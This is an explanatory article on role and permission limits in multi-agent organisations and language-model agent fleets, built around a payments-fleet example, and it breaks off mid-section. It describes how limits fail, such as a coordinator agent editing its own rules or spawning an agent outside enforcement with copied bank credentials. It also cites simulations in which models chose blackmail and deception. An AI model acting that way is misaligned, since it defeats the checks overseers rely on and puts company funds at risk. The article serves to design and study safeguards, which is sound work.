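# Role and permission limits in multi-agent organisations, and whether run-time reorganisation can undo them in AI agent fleets

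## Background: roles, norms and fleets of AI agents

Role and permission limits are rules that restrict what members of an organisation may do according to the positions they hold. For example, a shop may let any cashier open the till but no shelf-stacker. Since about 2000, computer scientists have written such rules for organisations whose members are programs. Teams of AI language models now also divide their work by role, and they can reorganise themselves partway through a job by starting new members, merging two roles into one or reassigning tasks. A limit written for one arrangement of the team may therefore have to hold in an arrangement its designer never saw.

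### Agents, tools and handoffs

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Trading programs that bid against each other in an online auction are an example.

For most of the field's history, programmers wrote out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Language-model agents differ, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. Their behaviour comes from what a model learned in training and is steered by prompts, memory and tools, and nobody can read its rules directly from the model.

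A language model alone takes in text and produces text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop that turns it into an agent. In each round, the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons, plans, picks an action, carries it out through a tool and stores the result. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The model only writes a request to use the tool, and ordinary software around the model executes or refuses it. This separation matters for limits because the software can refuse a request however good the model's reasons sound.

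An agent fleet is a group of language-model agents deployed together, with tools, on shared work. In many fleets one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts. A subagent is an agent that the orchestrator starts to do one of those parts. A handoff transfers a task and its instructions from one agent to another. The receiving agent may not know what the handoff leaves out, as can happen when hospital nurses change shifts. The risk is often greater for a new subagent, which may have nothing to go on except the text of the handoff.

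### Roles and norms

A role is a named position with duties and limits that apply to whichever agent fills it. In football, for example, only the referee may send a player off, even if a spectator knows the rules better. A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids the holder of a role to do something, such as the rule that the last employee to leave a shop must lock the door.

Norms include obligations, prohibitions and permissions. An obligation requires an act, such as paying for goods one has bought. A prohibition forbids an act, such as riding a train without a ticket. A permission allows an act without requiring it, as when a library member may borrow books. Permissions are awkward to formalise. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) observe that obligations and prohibitions translate into constraints on behaviour, but permissions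 do not seem to. Their example is permission to access a resource under an access-control system, and fleets depend on permissions of this kind. A limit such as "only the treasurer may sign cheques" combines a permission for the treasurer with a prohibition on everyone else. In a fleet, that prohibition must also cover agents created after the rule was written.

Agents, like people, can break norms. A system can either make violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or detect them and punish them afterwards. *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a barrier that opens only for a valid train ticket. Most obligations can't be regimented, because that would mean forcing an autonomous agent to act. To get a customer to pay, for example, a seller has to rely on incentives, and keeps the goods until the customer does.

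Boella and colleagues also include rule changes in their definition of a normative multi-agent system. Agents in such a system can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, they may modify them. The problem of agents rewriting their own limits therefore predates language models.

### From organisation models to role prompts

Early multi-agent platforms let any agent talk to any other. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, objected that this left each agent to check who it was dealing with, so a fraudulent agent could easily get in. They argued for designing the organisation first and the agents second. Their model, Agent/Group/Role (AGR), goes back to a 1998 paper by Ferber and Gutknecht. In AGR, every agent plays roles inside groups, and two agents may communicate only if they share a group. The organisational structure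 is whatever persists when members come and go. AGR assumes nothing about the minds of its agents, which may be as simple as ants or as intelligent as people, and this is a good reason to think such models could apply to language-model agents.

A related line of work in France and Brazil began with *MOISE* (Hannoun, Boissier and colleagues, 2000), which combined roles that constrain individual agents, links that regulate exchanges between them, and groups. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) extended this into MOISE+, which adds shared plans and connects roles to them through permissions and obligations. It also relies on a distinction between the organisation specification and the organisation entity, which matters a great deal for fleets. The specification is the written description of roles, groups, goals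 and norms, independent of the agents that fill the roles, like a restaurant's staffing plan. The entity is the running organisation, meaning which agents hold which roles and commitments at a given moment, like the crew working at the restaurant tonight.

Near the end of the MOISE+ paper, Hübner and colleagues say that they do not cover how an agent will, or won't, follow the norms. They also stress that their model has no command that creates an agent for a role. Agents already exist, and decide to accept a role and its rules. An orchestrator does what MOISE+ left out when it starts a subagent and writes its role description. The subagent never considered the rules before joining, and it may know only those that the orchestrator passed on.

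In OperA, the organisation's owners set the roles and norms. Each agent then joins by taking on a role and entering a social contract that describes its capabilities and responsibilities in that role. *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (Dignum, 2004), a doctoral thesis at Utrecht, developed the model, and *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) applied it to a knowledge-sharing system.

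Electronic institutions, a parallel tradition, are modelled on human institutions such as auction houses. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) presents software that checks an institution's rules for errors before it opens and enforces them while it runs. In the paper's example, a commodities market, only the institution's own staff agents can be trade managers. The designers also declared the trade manager and trader roles incompatible, so no agent can both run the market and trade in it.

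*Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, an overview by Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), lists "very few known real applications" among the drawbacks of AGR and remarks that nearly every organisational model had been used in only one application domain. Some of the software has survived, including Moise, which is now part of JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. Agents in JaCaMo can reason about the Moise specification, and the platform enforces it.

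Language-model frameworks revived roles in a much simpler form. Bădică and colleagues report that in CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, a role is part of an agent's "profile", which can be as simple as a role description written by hand. Usually this is a paragraph in the prompt telling the model, for example, that it is a reviewer and what reviewers do. *Agentic University* (2026) traces these systems back to AGR and MOISE+. This seems right as far as the division of labour goes. ChatDev, for instance, passes work between specialised roles through the stages of a software project.

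AI agent fleets have inherited less from earlier work on limits. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), a paper on reinsurance, points out that AutoGen and similar frameworks do not treat governance mechanisms as first-class components. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, likewise find that most current systems are only weakly grounded in roles and norms. They propose expressing role definitions through better persona descriptions, but this alone leaves the limit as text for the model to read. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that such text gives reliable control. They cite simulations in which leading models of 2025 chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were violating policy, and they propose returning to something like electronic institutions.

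A few researchers have started writing formal specifications for language-model teams. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation as a set of roles, an assignment of a model to each role, one coordination mechanism, and a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. At most one role may be accountable, and the software checks this when it loads the organisation. The check covers only the organisation as loaded, so somebody has to run it again if the fleet later rearranges itself.

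*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) calls fixed roles an anti-pattern, a common design habit that does more harm than good, because a language-model agent can switch from architect to analyst without retraining. That is a fair point about expertise, but it doesn't address roles that are separated to prevent fraud and error, as when a company has one person enter an invoice and another approve it. The paper also supports some limits on autonomy. In its experiments, near-total autonomy scored worst, at 0.503, against 0.724 for a bounded form in the pilot, and its proposed framework has a core of mission and values that only humans can change.

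Reorganisation is any change to the organisation specification or the organisation entity during operation. Minor forms are already familiar. *Agentic University* mentions Internet of Agents, which forms teams dynamically, and Magentic-One, which keeps a running record of tasks and progress and uses it to replan. Deliberate restructuring is rarer. Qi and colleagues find that existing systems largely cannot respond to a diagnosed failure by reassigning roles or changing the coordination structure, and they make that ability a research goal.

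### A payments fleet

Take a company that uses a fleet of four agents to pay its suppliers. The Coordinator is the orchestrator. The Preparer matches each invoice to an order and fills in the payee, account and amount. The Approver checks the result and accepts or rejects it. The Payer sends the money. The designers wrote two limits into the specification:

- Only the Payer may call the payment tool.
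- Whoever prepares a payment may not approve it.

The rule about preparing and approving is an example of separation of duties, the principle that different parties must carry out certain steps. Accountants used it long before computers existed.

Suppose 300 invoices pile up at the end of the month. The Coordinator starts two more Preparers, moves one of them to approving invoices when the approval queue grows, and adds the Payer's work to another agent's job. Do the two limits still hold?

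To put the question exactly, call the original specification S₀ and the original entity E₀. Each reorganisation turns the current pair (S, E) into a new pair. The question is whether both of these statements stay true in every pair the fleet can reach from (S₀, E₀):

- At any time t, an agent that calls the payment tool holds the Payer role at t.
- For any payment p, no agent that prepared p also approves p.

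The statements are the designers' own, whatever the specification contains by then. Otherwise a fleet could pass the test by deleting the rule.

The two limits also depend on different facts. Whether the payment-tool limit holds depends on who has which role at the moment of the call. If the Coordinator may appoint itself Payer, it can do so, pay, and step down again without breaking the limit, which then offers no real protection. So the power to hand out roles needs limits too. The limit on preparing and approving depends on what each agent has done before. An agent that prepared invoice 212 in the morning and became an Approver at noon has never held both roles at once, yet it can still approve its own work. To catch this, the fleet has to keep a record of who prepared what.

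### How a limit can fail

Someone may change the rule. Suppose the Coordinator can edit the specification and, to clear the backlog, adds the Preparer to the roles that may call the payment tool. From then on, every payment complies with the rules in force. An auditor who compares today's specification with S₀ will easily find the edit, but people will dispute whether the Coordinator had the authority to make it.

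A rule can also remain unchanged in the specification while nothing enforces it. For example, the designers may have built the check into the software that handles the original four agents' tool calls, and the Coordinator then starts a fifth agent outside that software, with a copy of the bank credentials. An auditor can't detect this by comparing specifications, and has to attempt the forbidden call and check whether the transfer goes through.

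A limit can also fail because the rule never reaches the agent that acts. Suppose the Coordinator tells an agent to get invoice 212 approved today, but leaves out the rule that whoever prepares an invoice may not approve it. The agent prepared 212 itself, and approves it. Nobody changed the rule, and the agent followed the instructions it received. Authorisation drift is this weakening or loss of a limit as agents restate a task and pass it on. The auditor has to read the handoffs to find where the limit was lost.

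These failures can combine, and one safeguard sometimes compensates when another fails. Drift does damage only where compliance depends on the agent knowing the rule. If the payment software checks that the caller holds the Payer role, it will refuse a badly briefed subagent that lacks the role. But this check doesn't protect invoice 212 unless the software also has a trustworthy record of who prepared it, and that record has to survive every split, merger and reassignment between preparation and payment.

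## What an organisation specification fixes at design time

A designer can write a limit as a rule about roles, jobs, messages or one agent, and a reorganisation affects each kind of rule differently. MOISE+ uses rules about roles and jobs, and its definitions are short enough to encode the whole payments fleet.

A MOISE+ specification has a structural part for roles and groups, a functional part for goals, and a normative part that links the two. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *Spécification structurelle, fonctionnelle et déontique d’organisations dans les SMA*, deliberately kept roles and goals independent, so an organisation can change its plans when circumstances change, keep its roles, and adjust only the norms that link them. Hübner (2013), in *Moise specifications*, formalised the version that the software implements. He writes a specification as ⟨id, SS, FS, NS⟩, where id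 is its name, SS the structural part, FS the functional part and NS the set of norms.

### Roles, links and groups

The structural part is a tuple ⟨R, <, rg, L⟩, where R is the set of roles, < is inheritance between roles, rg describes the top-level group, and L is the set of links.

Writing ρ < ρ′ makes ρ′ a sub-role of ρ, a more specialised version that inherits ρ's links, compatibilities and norms. The payments fleet can use an abstract role, Clerk, which no agent may hold directly, with Preparer, Approver and Payer as its sub-roles. A single link from the Coordinator to Clerk then applies to all three. If someone later adds a Night Payer as a sub-role of Payer, its holders inherit the permission to pay suppliers, although nobody wrote a rule about them. The 2002 paper gives the equation for inheriting norms correctly, but the 2013 draft has it backwards. Anyone who implemented the draft's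 version would give the Payer's permission to Clerk, and so to every Preparer and Approver.

A link ⟨s, t, k, p⟩ runs from role s to role t. Its type k is acquaintance (holders of s may know who holds t), communication (they may also send messages) or authority (they may also control the holders of t). The scope p says whether the link works within one group or between groups. Links don't carry norms, so the Coordinator's authority over the Payer lets it direct the Payer but not pay anyone itself. It is unclear what "control" means in practice. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier's *S-Moise+* presents middleware that enforces the specification except for authority links, because enforcing those would probably mean changing how the agents reason.

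Agents hold roles only inside groups. A group specification ⟨id, compat, maxrp, minrp, maxsg, minsg⟩ sets the maximum and minimum number of agents in each role and the maximum and minimum number of each type of subgroup. A group is well formed when it meets all these limits. In Hübner and colleagues' example of a soccer team, a defence group needs exactly one goalkeeper and three backs, and may have one leader.

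The function compat gives, for each role, the roles that the same agent may hold alongside it. Two different roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise. This default suits separation of duties, but other rules in the model can quietly undo it. Because sub-roles inherit compatibility, a soccer leader who may also play back may keep goal too, since goalkeeper is a sub-role of back. Compatibility is also transitive:

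ρ ∈ compat(ρ′) and ρ′ ∈ compat(ρ″) imply ρ ∈ compat(ρ″)

Suppose the designers want the Coordinator to stand in for a missing Preparer or Approver, and declare it compatible with each of them in both directions. Then Preparer ∈ compat(Coordinator) and Coordinator ∈ compat(Approver), so Preparer ∈ compat(Approver). One agent may now prepare and approve at the same time, although nobody declared those two roles compatible. Wanting a flexible stand-in is normal, but in this model adding one removes the separation between the roles it covers.

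Splitting a group causes a different problem, because some limits apply only within a single group. The 2002 paper defines role compatibility both within a group and between groups, but the 2013 formalisation covers only roles within one group and leaves the rest to future work. If the fleet splits into a domestic and a foreign payments group, the 2013 definition lets one agent prepare payments in one group and approve payments in the other. The S-Moise+ middleware would block this, because it also checks the roles an agent holds in other groups. The maximum number of agents in a role is also set per group, so a limit of one Payer allows two after the split, one in each group.

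### Goals, missions and norms

The functional part ⟨M, G, S⟩ contains missions, goals and schemes. A scheme breaks one collective goal into a tree of subgoals, which agents pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. For a single invoice, two plans are enough:

- settled = prepared, approved, paid
- prepared = matched, filled

The commas indicate sequence, so no agent can record *paid* before *approved*. An Approver that rejects an invoice declares *approved* impossible. A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to as a whole. An agent that commits to the mission mPrepare, for instance, becomes responsible for both *matched* and *filled*.

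Each norm has the form ⟨id, c, ρ, d, m, ttf⟩ and means that when condition c holds, the holders of role ρ may or must commit to mission m before the deadline ttf. The type d is either "permitted" or "obliged", and an obligation includes permission. There is no type for prohibitions, and none is needed, because an agent may commit to a mission only if a norm connects that mission to one of its roles, so leaving out the norm has the same effect as a ban.

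In these terms, the payments fleet looks like this:

| Role | Holders | Links | Incompatible with | Mission (goals) | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Authority over Clerk | Preparer, Approver, Payer | mOpen (*settled*) | May commit |
| Preparer | 1–3 | Communication with Clerk and Coordinator | Coordinator, Approver, Payer | mPrepare (*matched*, *filled*) | Must commit within a day |
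| Approver | 1–2 | Communication with Clerk and Coordinator | Coordinator, Preparer, Payer | mApprove (*approved*) | Must commit within a day |
| Payer | 1 | Communication with Clerk and Coordinator | Coordinator, Preparer, Approver | mPay (*paid*) | Must commit within a day |

Every invoice gets its own running copy of the scheme, and exactly one agent takes on each mission per invoice. Once one Preparer has taken on invoice 212, the other Preparers no longer have to take it on. The Coordinator can start the scheme because it has permission for mOpen, the mission that contains the root goal.

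Agents are named in the organisation entity, not in the specification. Hübner defines the entity as ⟨OS, A, GI, SI⟩: the specification, the agents, and the groups and schemes they have created. Each group has a record of who holds which role, and each scheme has one of who has committed to which mission and who has achieved which goals.

Adding two Preparers for the month-end rush changes only the entity, since the table allows three. Moving one of them to approving also changes only the entity, provided that agent has finished its missions. Giving the Payer role to an agent that holds another role requires a new specification, because Payer is incompatible with every other role. Boissier and Hübner (2009), in *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, also count each agent's own picture of the entity, and note that these pictures may be inconsistent. A subagent that has only its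 handoff to rely on is working from such a picture.

### How far MOISE+ covers the two limits

The payment-tool limit has a fairly direct counterpart in the specification. Only Payer has a norm for mPay, so only a Payer can commit to paying an invoice, however many agents the fleet adds. But the specification doesn't determine which agent may become the Payer. When an agent asks for a role, S-Moise+ checks that the group includes the role, that the role is below its maximum number of agents, and that it is compatible with the agent's other roles in any group. If the Payer gives up the role, a newly started agent with no roles passes all these checks.

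The limit on preparing and approving has no direct counterpart. Role incompatibility comes close, but an agent may give up a role once it has finished that role's missions, so the Preparer of invoice 212 can still become an Approver at noon. The entity contains the information needed to catch this, because the scheme for 212 records who achieved which goals, but it is difficult to write a norm that uses it. The designers can't write a prohibition. They could try a conditional permission, under which Approvers may commit to mApprove if they did not prepare the invoice. But Hübner's rules for translating a specification into the program that the platform runs drop the condition and reduce every norm to the fact that the role may commit to the mission.

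The minimum and maximum number of agents per mission can still protect invoice 212, as a side effect. A scheme is well formed only when every unfinished mission has its minimum number of agents, and until then none of the scheme's goals can be worked on. With a minimum of one, some agent has to commit to mApprove for invoice 212 before anyone starts preparing it. That agent can't be the Preparer, because committing to both missions at once requires both roles. With a maximum of one, no other agent can join mApprove later, and the committed agent can't leave before the mission is finished. So when the agent that was Preparer in the morning becomes Approver at noon, it can approve other agents' invoices but not 212, which is the rule the designers wanted.

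This is a fragile way to get it, because hardly anyone reading the specification would recognise a minimum of one as a control against fraud, and the default varies. The 2002 paper sets the default minimum for a mission at one agent, while the *Moise tutorial* by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2010) sets it at zero. With a minimum of zero, preparation can begin before 212 has an Approver, and the Preparer can later take that role. The role also becomes vacant if 212's Approver crashes and the Coordinator looks for a replacement.

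### A mission is not a tool

A MOISE+ permission allows an agent to commit to a mission. The commitment is only an entry in a record and doesn't give the agent access to any tool. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, shows how the platform and the agent divide the work in a team version of the video game Bomberman. When an agent commits to the exploration mission, the platform generates the goal of finding an unexplored area. The agent uses its own plans to find one, then reports that it has achieved the goal.

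Likewise, a Preparer in the payments fleet that had a copy of the bank credentials could send money without committing to anything. It would break no MOISE+ norm as long as it didn't report *paid* as achieved. A Payer could also report *paid* without sending any money.

The model's designers knew about the gap, and the 2002 paper announces a further part of the model, then in development, to define what agents may access in their environment. In 2009 Boissier and Hübner proposed organisational artifacts, shared software objects that agents use to adopt roles and commit to missions. These artifacts block forbidden organisational actions, such as adopting a role that is already full. Boissier and Hübner suggest that linking them to other objects that guard resources could control access to the resources too.

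A software fleet therefore needs an extra mapping from missions to tool rights, and whoever builds the fleet has to supply it. The obvious version lists the tools for each mission, for example tools(mPay) = {transfer}. Software in front of the tools then lets agent a call tool t for the invoice with scheme s if, for some mission m,

a ∈ commitmentsₛ(m) and t ∈ tools(m)

This is better than giving the tool to the role, because the Payer may then pay only the invoices it has taken on. But it conflicts with the staffing numbers that protect invoice 212. Under those numbers, the Payer must commit before preparation starts, so it could pay 212 before anyone had approved it. Attaching tools to goals avoids this, because the transfer tool is then available only to an agent whose mission includes *paid*, and only after the Approver has recorded *approved*.

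With that mapping in place, the payment-tool limit holds if three conditions are met: only Payers may commit to mPay, no other goal opens the transfer tool, and no agent can reach the bank except through the check. MOISE+ handles the first condition. The other two depend on the surrounding software, and a reorganisation can break them without changing the specification, for example by merging two agents and giving the result both sets of credentials.

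### The fleet as an electronic institution

In *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (2005), Arcos, Esteva and colleagues assume that agents in an electronic institution affect their shared environment only by sending messages. Their specification tool, ISLANDER, lets a designer define a vocabulary, a set of roles and the relations between roles. The designer then draws scenes, which are graphs of conversations between roles, with the permitted messages on the arcs. Each scene also sets a minimum and maximum number of agents for each role.

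Huget, Esteva and colleagues (2002), in *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, give the full code of a scene in which a fish market admits buyers. A buyer sends a login and password, and the admitter accepts or denies the request. An approval scene for the payments fleet can follow the same pattern:

```
w0 → w1  request (?x Preparer) (?y Approver) (approve ?invoice ?payee ?amount)
w1 → w2  accept  (!y Approver) (!x Preparer) (approved !invoice)
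w1 → w4  deny    (!y Approver) (!x Preparer) (refused !invoice)
w2 → w3  request (!y Approver) (?z Payer) (pay !invoice !payee !amount)
w3 → w4  inform  (!z Payer) (all) (paid !invoice)
```

A question mark gives a variable its value, and an exclamation mark requires the value it already has. The decision on invoice 212 must therefore come from the Approver that received the request. If the Preparer becomes an Approver at noon, it still can't answer its own request. A constraint x ≠ y on the opening arc also stops an agent from sending the request to itself. The Payer must receive the same payee and amount that the Approver saw. A designer can't express any of this in MOISE+, because its norms refer to roles and missions but not to a message's content or the previous message's sender.

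The scene only prevents the agent that submitted invoice 212 from approving it, and that agent might not be the one that prepared it. This protection also ends with the scene. If the Approver disappears and the fleet opens a new scene for invoice 212, the variables start empty, and another agent could submit the invoice to its original Preparer for approval.

Electronic institutions address the problem of tools by representing physical actions as messages, as d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain in *Communicating Open Systems*. In their fish auction, the auctioneer's declaration that a box is sold triggers the transfer from the buyer's bank account. In the payments fleet, the Approver's request to the Payer could trigger the transfer, and no agent would need bank credentials. This works only if agents have no other way to act. Arcos and colleagues assume this, and in principle their design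 excludes whatever happens outside the institution. The assumption fails for a language-model agent with a command line and network access.

Designers can also control the routes between scenes, through a network that Arcos and colleagues call the performative structure. Their example is MASFIT, a system that lets software agents bid in several Mediterranean fish auctions at once. A buyer's agent must gain admission to the federation of auction houses, then to each house separately. A payments fleet could likewise make the approval scene the only way into a payment scene. The similar "governance graph" that Pierucci and colleagues propose for language-model agents defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how to record the evidence.

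Since a scene is a finite graph, software can also search it for design errors. Huget and colleagues translated scenes into the input language of SPIN, a program that explores the possible states of a system, to test whether a scene can end cleanly from every state. Their translation used a single agent for the whole scene, so it tested the conversation's structure but not the participants' behaviour.

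ISLANDER lacks the MOISE+ plan of goals, which is independent of how agents communicate. A MOISE+ Preparer can match an invoice by any method, using any messages it needs.

### The fleet in OperA

OperA assumes that an organisation has to specify its overall requirements but can't count on particular agents to act as its designers expected (Aldewereld, Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues, *OperA/ALIVE/OperettA*). It therefore separates the requirements from what each agent has agreed to. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) set out the framework that later became OperA. The framework's organisational model contains roles, norms and scenes. A social model adds each agent's social contract with the organisation, and an interaction model adds contracts between agents.

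OperA's scenes are looser than ISLANDER's. They list landmarks, which are conditions the interaction must meet, such as approval before payment. The agents work out the rest, so adding landmarks leaves them less to decide.

Relations between roles include conflict (⊗) and transformation (⇒). Dignum and colleagues describe conflict as defining separation of duties, but it only prevents an agent from playing both roles at the same time. Transformation allows the holder of one role to move into another later. A designer could specify both Preparer ⊗ Approver and Preparer ⇒ Approver, and the noon switch from Preparer to Approver would then be within the rules.

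A social contract can prevent an agent from approving an invoice it prepared. The contract covers the agent's role, the rules that apply, the period, the conditions and the sanctions. The agent's contract as Approver could run from noon to midnight and forbid it to approve invoice 212 or any other invoice it prepared. MOISE+ cannot express such a term because its norms bind whoever holds a role, and neither can ISLANDER, where all holders of a role should have the same rights and duties.

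OperA also describes actions by their results, since the organisation can't see inside its agents. A designer can specify that only the Payer may cause money to leave the account, whichever tool is used. This rule is closer to what the company cares about than a list of tools, but agents can break it. In the logic behind the contracts, an obligation on agent a to bring about φ marks the states where φ holds as preferable, but a may still end up in a state where φ doesn't hold. The contract can then impose a sanction, and can name other agents to monitor compliance and apply the sanction.

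Dignum and colleagues leave open how to negotiate a contract with an agent whose inner workings are unknown. In a fleet, the Coordinator would probably write the contract and put it in the subagent's initial prompt, so the subagent would agree to it only in a weak sense.

They do suggest a useful rule that an agent taking over a role must also take over the contracts its predecessor accepted. A new Approver would then inherit all the open approvals. But the ban on approving invoice 212 applies to the agent that prepared the invoice, so it must still apply to that agent after it changes roles.

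## How role limits are enforced: prevention, monitoring and prompts

A ban on approving invoice 212 has no effect until software or another agent enforces it. Regimentation prevents the forbidden approval, while detection and sanction respond after it happens, by penalising the agent or repairing the damage.

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, give both an exact form in a small programming language. A program keeps brute facts about the agents' shared world apart from institutional facts, such as the fact that a violation has occurred. Counts-as rules derive institutional facts from brute ones. Sanction rules work in the other direction and turn a violation into a new brute fact, such as a fine. Part of the payments fleet might look like this:

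```
Effects:         {filled_212} approve_a {approved_212_by_a}
Counts-as rules: {prepared_212_by_a, approved_212_by_a} ⇒ {viol⊥}
                 {paid_212, late_212} ⇒ {viol1}
Sanction rules:  {viol1} ⇒ {payer_suspended}
```

When agent a tries to approve the invoice, the interpreter works out the state that would result and applies the counts-as rules to it. If the result contains the symbol viol⊥, the interpreter blocks the action. Otherwise the action takes place, and the interpreter adds any sanctions. A designer can therefore switch from punishing an act to blocking it by changing one symbol. If the initial state is free of viol⊥, every later state is too, because each action has to pass the same check.

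This guarantee assumes that the interpreter monitors every external action and alone determines its effects. It does not cover an agent that reaches the bank by another route. The interpreter also recomputes the institutional facts after every action, so information about past actions survives only if the brute facts record it. If merging two agents loses the fact that agent a prepared invoice 212, the rule stays in the program but never applies to that invoice again.

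### When each kind of enforcement is possible

Regimentation requires every way of performing an act to pass through software that can detect that the act is forbidden before it takes effect. It suits prohibitions better than duties. Sanctions can cover both, but they require someone to notice the violation and the agent to have something that a sanction can take away.

Even a check that never fails can only block commands, and other events can still cause the outcome a rule is meant to prevent. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes this point about buildings, where software can refuse a heating command but can't guarantee the room's temperature. Similarly, under a rule that the company's account must never fall below €10,000, a check can refuse the fleet's transfers, but a direct debit can still take the balance below the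 limit. The check also has to count transfers already in progress, because two Payers could each request a transfer that would keep the balance above the limit alone but not together.

### What the classical middleware checks

S-Moise+ puts a central component, the OrgManager, in charge of the organisation's records. Agents reach it through an interface called the OrgBox. Suppose the Payer has left, and a new agent D wants to pay invoice 212. In the scheme that Hübner and colleagues describe, the following happens:

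1. D asks to adopt the Payer role in the payments group. The OrgManager checks that the group has this role, that a place is free, and that D holds no incompatible role. It then records the role or denies the request.
2. D asks to commit to mPay for invoice 212. The OrgManager checks that the scheme is unfinished, that D has a role in a group responsible for the scheme, and that a norm permits or obliges this role to take on mPay.
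3. Once the Approver has reported *approved*, the OrgManager tells D that it may now pursue *paid*.
4. D reports *paid*. The OrgManager accepts the report only from an agent committed to a mission that includes this goal.

The published check on the number of agents in a role requires only that the number of current holders be less than or equal to the maximum. Taken literally, this would admit a second Payer when the maximum is one. This is probably a slip in the text, since the paper elsewhere lists the maximum among the constraints the software guarantees, but anyone reimplementing the check should be aware of it.

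S-Moise+ prevents agents from making disallowed entries in the records, but it doesn't force them to meet their obligations. In the paper's soccer example, a midfielder named Lucio is obliged to join an attack but hasn't yet committed to it. The OrgManager can work out which missions he is obliged to commit to and tell him, but he has to make the commitment himself. Dastani and colleagues point out that the framework has no built-in response if he never does.

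AMELI, the platform that runs electronic institutions designed in ISLANDER, goes further. According to Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the key aspect of ISLANDER is that agents can never violate the norms. In the approval scene, for example, an *accept* message has no effect before a request has arrived, even if the agent doesn't understand the rule. But an Approver can still fail to reply, which stalls the scene.

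Later versions of the Moise platform replaced the OrgManager. Interpreting a high-level specification directly had proved cumbersome, so Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2011), in *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations*, translate it automatically into a simpler program of norms and obligations, which the platform then interprets. Designers still write the specification in terms of roles, groups and goals.

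According to the MOISE documentation, two kinds of shared object now monitor agents, one for groups and one for schemes. They send signals when an obligation arises, when an agent fulfils it or fails to, and when a norm failure occurs. In one of the documentation's examples, three agents write a paper together. One of them, Carol, commits to the collaborator's mission and ignores any obligation to take on another, and her program only prints a line saying so. The platform supplies the signal needed to trigger a sanction, but a designer who wants sanctions has to add an agent that listens for the signal and responds.

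### What a monitor misses

A monitor watches actions or messages and checks them against the norms. If it observes exactly the same thing in a run that obeys the norms and a run that breaks them, it has to give both the same verdict, so it either misses the violation or raises a false alarm about the compliant run.

For example, suppose the monitor sits at the bank connection and observes only who pays which invoice. In one run, agent A prepares invoice 212 and agent B approves it. In another, B does both. The transfers look identical, so no monitor there can tell the runs apart unless it also observes preparation and approval. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) draws on a general result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that the enforceable policies are those a monitor can decide by observing execution.

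A related problem is that no finite record can prove a breach of a duty that has no deadline. If the Approver must "eventually" deal with an invoice, it might still do so tomorrow. The deadline in a MOISE+ norm lets a monitor judge whether the Approver has failed.

A wider view also helps only if the records are complete. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that a shared log lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A file lock and a safer way of writing reduced the loss to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. In a payments fleet, the lost record could be the one naming the Preparer of invoice 212, and a correct check would then let that agent approve the invoice. Growing the fleet from four agents to ten makes such losses more likely, even if the rules stay the same.

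### Role text in a prompt

Role limits in most language-model fleets are sentences in a prompt. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, call this the degenerate case of a role, because nothing enforces the sentences. If a prompt forbids an agent to approve its own work, the agent can still do so, which means the prompt isn't regimentation. Nor is it a sanction, because it doesn't detect violations or attach consequences to them.

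Role prompts change how agents behave. Yang and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to teams of three agents: a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. With role prompts, all three agents proposed their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. When the researchers deleted the roles, the figure rose to at least 85%. The prompt had told the Planner not to give an answer, and the Planner mostly complied. But nothing in the task pushed it to disobey, so the experiment did not test the limit under pressure, when it matters most.

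In a harder test of prompts, Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. That figure includes cases where a model asked for approval, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request, so it overstates the risk where a person answers. The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

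### Rules with fines

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares role text with monitored sanctions to test the approach that Pierucci and colleagues had proposed. In a Cournot market, two language-model firms repeatedly choose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as its total output rises. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can collude by each specialising in a different good.

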